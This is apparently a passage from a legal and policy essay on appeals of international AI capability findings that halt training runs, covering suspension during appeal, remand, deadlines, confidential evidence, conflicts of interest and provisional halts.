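An AI capability finding should stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise a state could appeal to gain time to finish its training run. Under UNCITRAL's draft, a ruling stops being final and binding once the tribunal registers an appeal. That is sensible when the dispute is about money, which the loser can pay later. Appeals to the Court of Justice of the European Union do not in principle suspend the decision under appeal, although an annulled EU rule can stay in force until the appeal ends, as the titanium dioxide classification did.

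The appeals body should be able to lift a halt within days in an obvious case, for example if the expert panel tested the wrong model or gave no reasons. The state should have to show both that it will probably win the appeal and that continuing the halted work would not create the danger the trigger is meant to prevent. The second condition will be hard to meet if the state's only complaint is that the panel did not explain its finding adequately.

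Under the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues, a political body could undermine this rule. The treaty's technical body may pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, and the pause lasts until that body considers it safe to continue. But any member of the Executive Council may veto the technical body's decisions. As the text stands, the United States or China could veto a pause in its own training. Another state with a complaint would have to take it to the same council, since the draft creates no court.

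### Deciding the case or sending it back

The appeals body should substitute its own finding only when the answer follows from the agreement. For example, if the agreement required the whole Wilson interval to be at or above 50%, and the expert panel had rounded a lower bound of 49.5% up to 50%, the judges could correct that error of law without more testing.

The appeals judges should remand the case if the result depends on the six runs. The WTO Appellate Body had no power to remand. Under UNCITRAL's draft, appeals judges should preferably make a final decision, even if they have to find facts themselves, and remand the case when they cannot finish it. For capability findings, the judges should prefer remand, because the scientists can find new facts much more easily than the judges can.

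A remand could also be cheap. In the example, 56 further runs without the extra access, at the same 59% success rate, would bring the total to 53 successes in 90 and the probability to just over 95%. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, the extra runs would cost less than $10,000, which is probably far less than the cost of a legal argument about six old runs.

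The expert panel must fix the number of new runs in advance and count every valid one. Otherwise, one side could keep asking for more tests until it got a favorable result by chance. UNCITRAL's draft offers a useful limit on second appeals. They could cover only whether the first tribunal followed its instructions and any new matters that arose from the remand.

### Deadlines

UNCITRAL's draft gives a party 120 days to appeal, and provisionally gives the judges 180 days after the last written submission to decide. A halt could therefore last more than ten months. By then, even a state that won its appeal might have lost the lead that Finke describes.

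Scher and colleagues propose much shorter deadlines. Under their draft, a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. They want decisions to come quickly enough that states will wait for them before taking "protective actions", which in the draft can include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. This is a strong reason for short deadlines, but five days is very little time for a judge to examine the logs of 40 attacks.

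A timetable of two weeks to appeal, 30 days to decide and another 30 days for any remand seems workable. The parties would know the issues from the start, because the state would already have commented on the expert panel's draft. Sports arbitrators at the Olympics decide in about a day, though usually on simpler records.

The agreement also needs a rule for when the appeals body cannot sit. Otherwise a state could stall a finding by appealing it, as losing states now can at the WTO. If a capability finding became final when no judges were available by the deadline, a state that wanted to keep training would gain nothing by blocking appointments. Governments that wanted training halted might then block appointments instead, so judges should stay in office until the states replace them.

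### New evidence

The judges should review the finding on the evidence that the expert panel had or could reasonably have obtained. Evidence that appears later should go back to the panel. If the state produced an expert report for the first time on appeal, the judges would have to assess it without the panel's opinion, which would be close to de novo review.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company with new reasons for the Commission to reassess its model's classification must wait six months before asking it to do so. If the Commission keeps the classification, the company must wait another six months before asking again, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online version of that article of the Act.

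Six months is too long to wait between requests for review during a halt, because testers could find and correct a fault in a week. But without a limit, a state could keep the expert panel busy with constant requests. The agreement could allow one request a month, and an immediate one if the state shows a fault that would change the result by itself. Evidence that a system is more capable than the panel thought should face no waiting period, because the other states would be exposed in the meantime.

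### Evidence that one side may not see

A capability test can involve company secrets, details of a dangerous attack and information about a state's computing facilities. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the EU's scientific panel. When the Commission obtains documents from a company at the panel's request, only the scientist leading the task and the appointed contributors may see them, and only for a limited time. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors could read training data at the facility but not take it away.

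Confidentiality rules protect secrets, but in an appeal both sides must be able to answer the evidence. Secret test logs create the same problem as the ICJ's "phantom experts", whose advice the parties never saw. As a reasonable compromise, each side could appoint a few lawyers and scientists with security clearance to examine the full record at a secure site. The judges would publish their reasons with the dangerous details removed.

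The expert panel may also keep its test tasks secret from the state, because developers who know the tasks in advance can train a model to pass or fail them. After the finding, though, the state has to see what its system was asked to do. The panel could disclose the tasks to the state's cleared representatives and then stop using them. Each appeal would then require the panel to replace the disclosed tasks, and good tasks take months to build.

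If the state refuses to hand over logs, the judges should be free to assume that the logs would have supported a halt. Otherwise, a state could benefit from withholding evidence, as the United States and Canada did over the hormone MGA.

### Conflicts of interest

Suppose one of the seven members in the majority had designed the test network and argued that its setup error was harmless. She would be judging criticism of her own work, as two experts did in the second hormones case. She should explain the network to the other members but not vote.

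A ban on everyone with ties to the industry would leave few experts. Mougan and colleagues include officials of the European AI Office, a member of the testing organisation METR, and a researcher who declares an equity interest in Irregular, a company that tests models. Their article illustrates how closely regulators and testers work together, though these ties do not make it wrong.

During their two-year term, members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Past employment therefore does not automatically disqualify them. They must declare other interests, and the European Commission publishes the declarations. An international panel should be stricter when it reviews a particular system and exclude anyone who recently worked for the system's developer or for a direct competitor, since a competitor may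 gain from a halt.

The EU rules also partly address the problem of a scientist who supports an alert about a model and then evaluates that model. Before appointing a panel member as an evaluator, the Commission must consider whether the appointment would affect her independence in her current work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over that work. But the rule does not expressly prevent her from running an evaluation that tests her own alert.

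Judges need similar rules. UNCITRAL's draft would keep a judge off any case that involves her own state. If the appeals judges overturn a ruling because of bias, either party can have a new tribunal hear the case. Either party should also be able to get a new review of a capability finding overturned for bias, with new scientists replacing at least the members who had a conflict.

### Halting before the evidence is complete

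If the judges set aside the finding because of the six runs, the system would still have an 84% probability of meeting the trigger. It would be strange to let training continue at full speed while the scientists repeat the test. The agreement could allow a provisional halt, similar to a provisional measure under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement.

The evidence for a provisional halt should not have to overturn what scientists believed before. The WTO Appellate Body rejected the "critical mass" test in 2008 for that reason. The EU's scientific panel needs only "reason to suspect" a concrete risk before it issues an alert, according to the European Commission's *Recital 163*. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly proposes that developers in a government-led AI project should have to report a capability at a threshold below the one where the risk becomes unacceptable.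 The gap between the thresholds would give the expert panel time to prepare better tests.

Decisions that place a greater burden on the state could require votes from more members. In the EU, a third of the scientific panel can authorise a request for a company's documents, but issuing an alert requires a majority. In the example, three of the nine scientists could demand more tests, and five could order a provisional halt.

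A provisional halt also needs an end date, because a cautious panel could otherwise extend it indefinitely. Europe's provisional ban on meat treated with five hormones had lasted five years when the Appellate Body ruled on it. In Scher and colleagues' draft, emergency changes to the limits on computing power lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. Thirty days would be ample for the 56 extra runs. The expert panel should have to state at the start what evidence is missing and how it will get that evidence, and a single extension should require more votes than the original order.

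More tests will not resolve every case. If a system's true success rate were 52%, the expert panel would need about 1,700 runs to reach a 95% probability that the rate was at least 50%. The states should therefore decide in the agreement what happens if the result is still unclear when time runs out. If they would rather risk a needless halt than a missed capability, they could make the halt permanent at a lower probability, such as 70%. If they would rather risk missing a capability, training would resume under monitoring, and the expert panel would test the system again as it improved.
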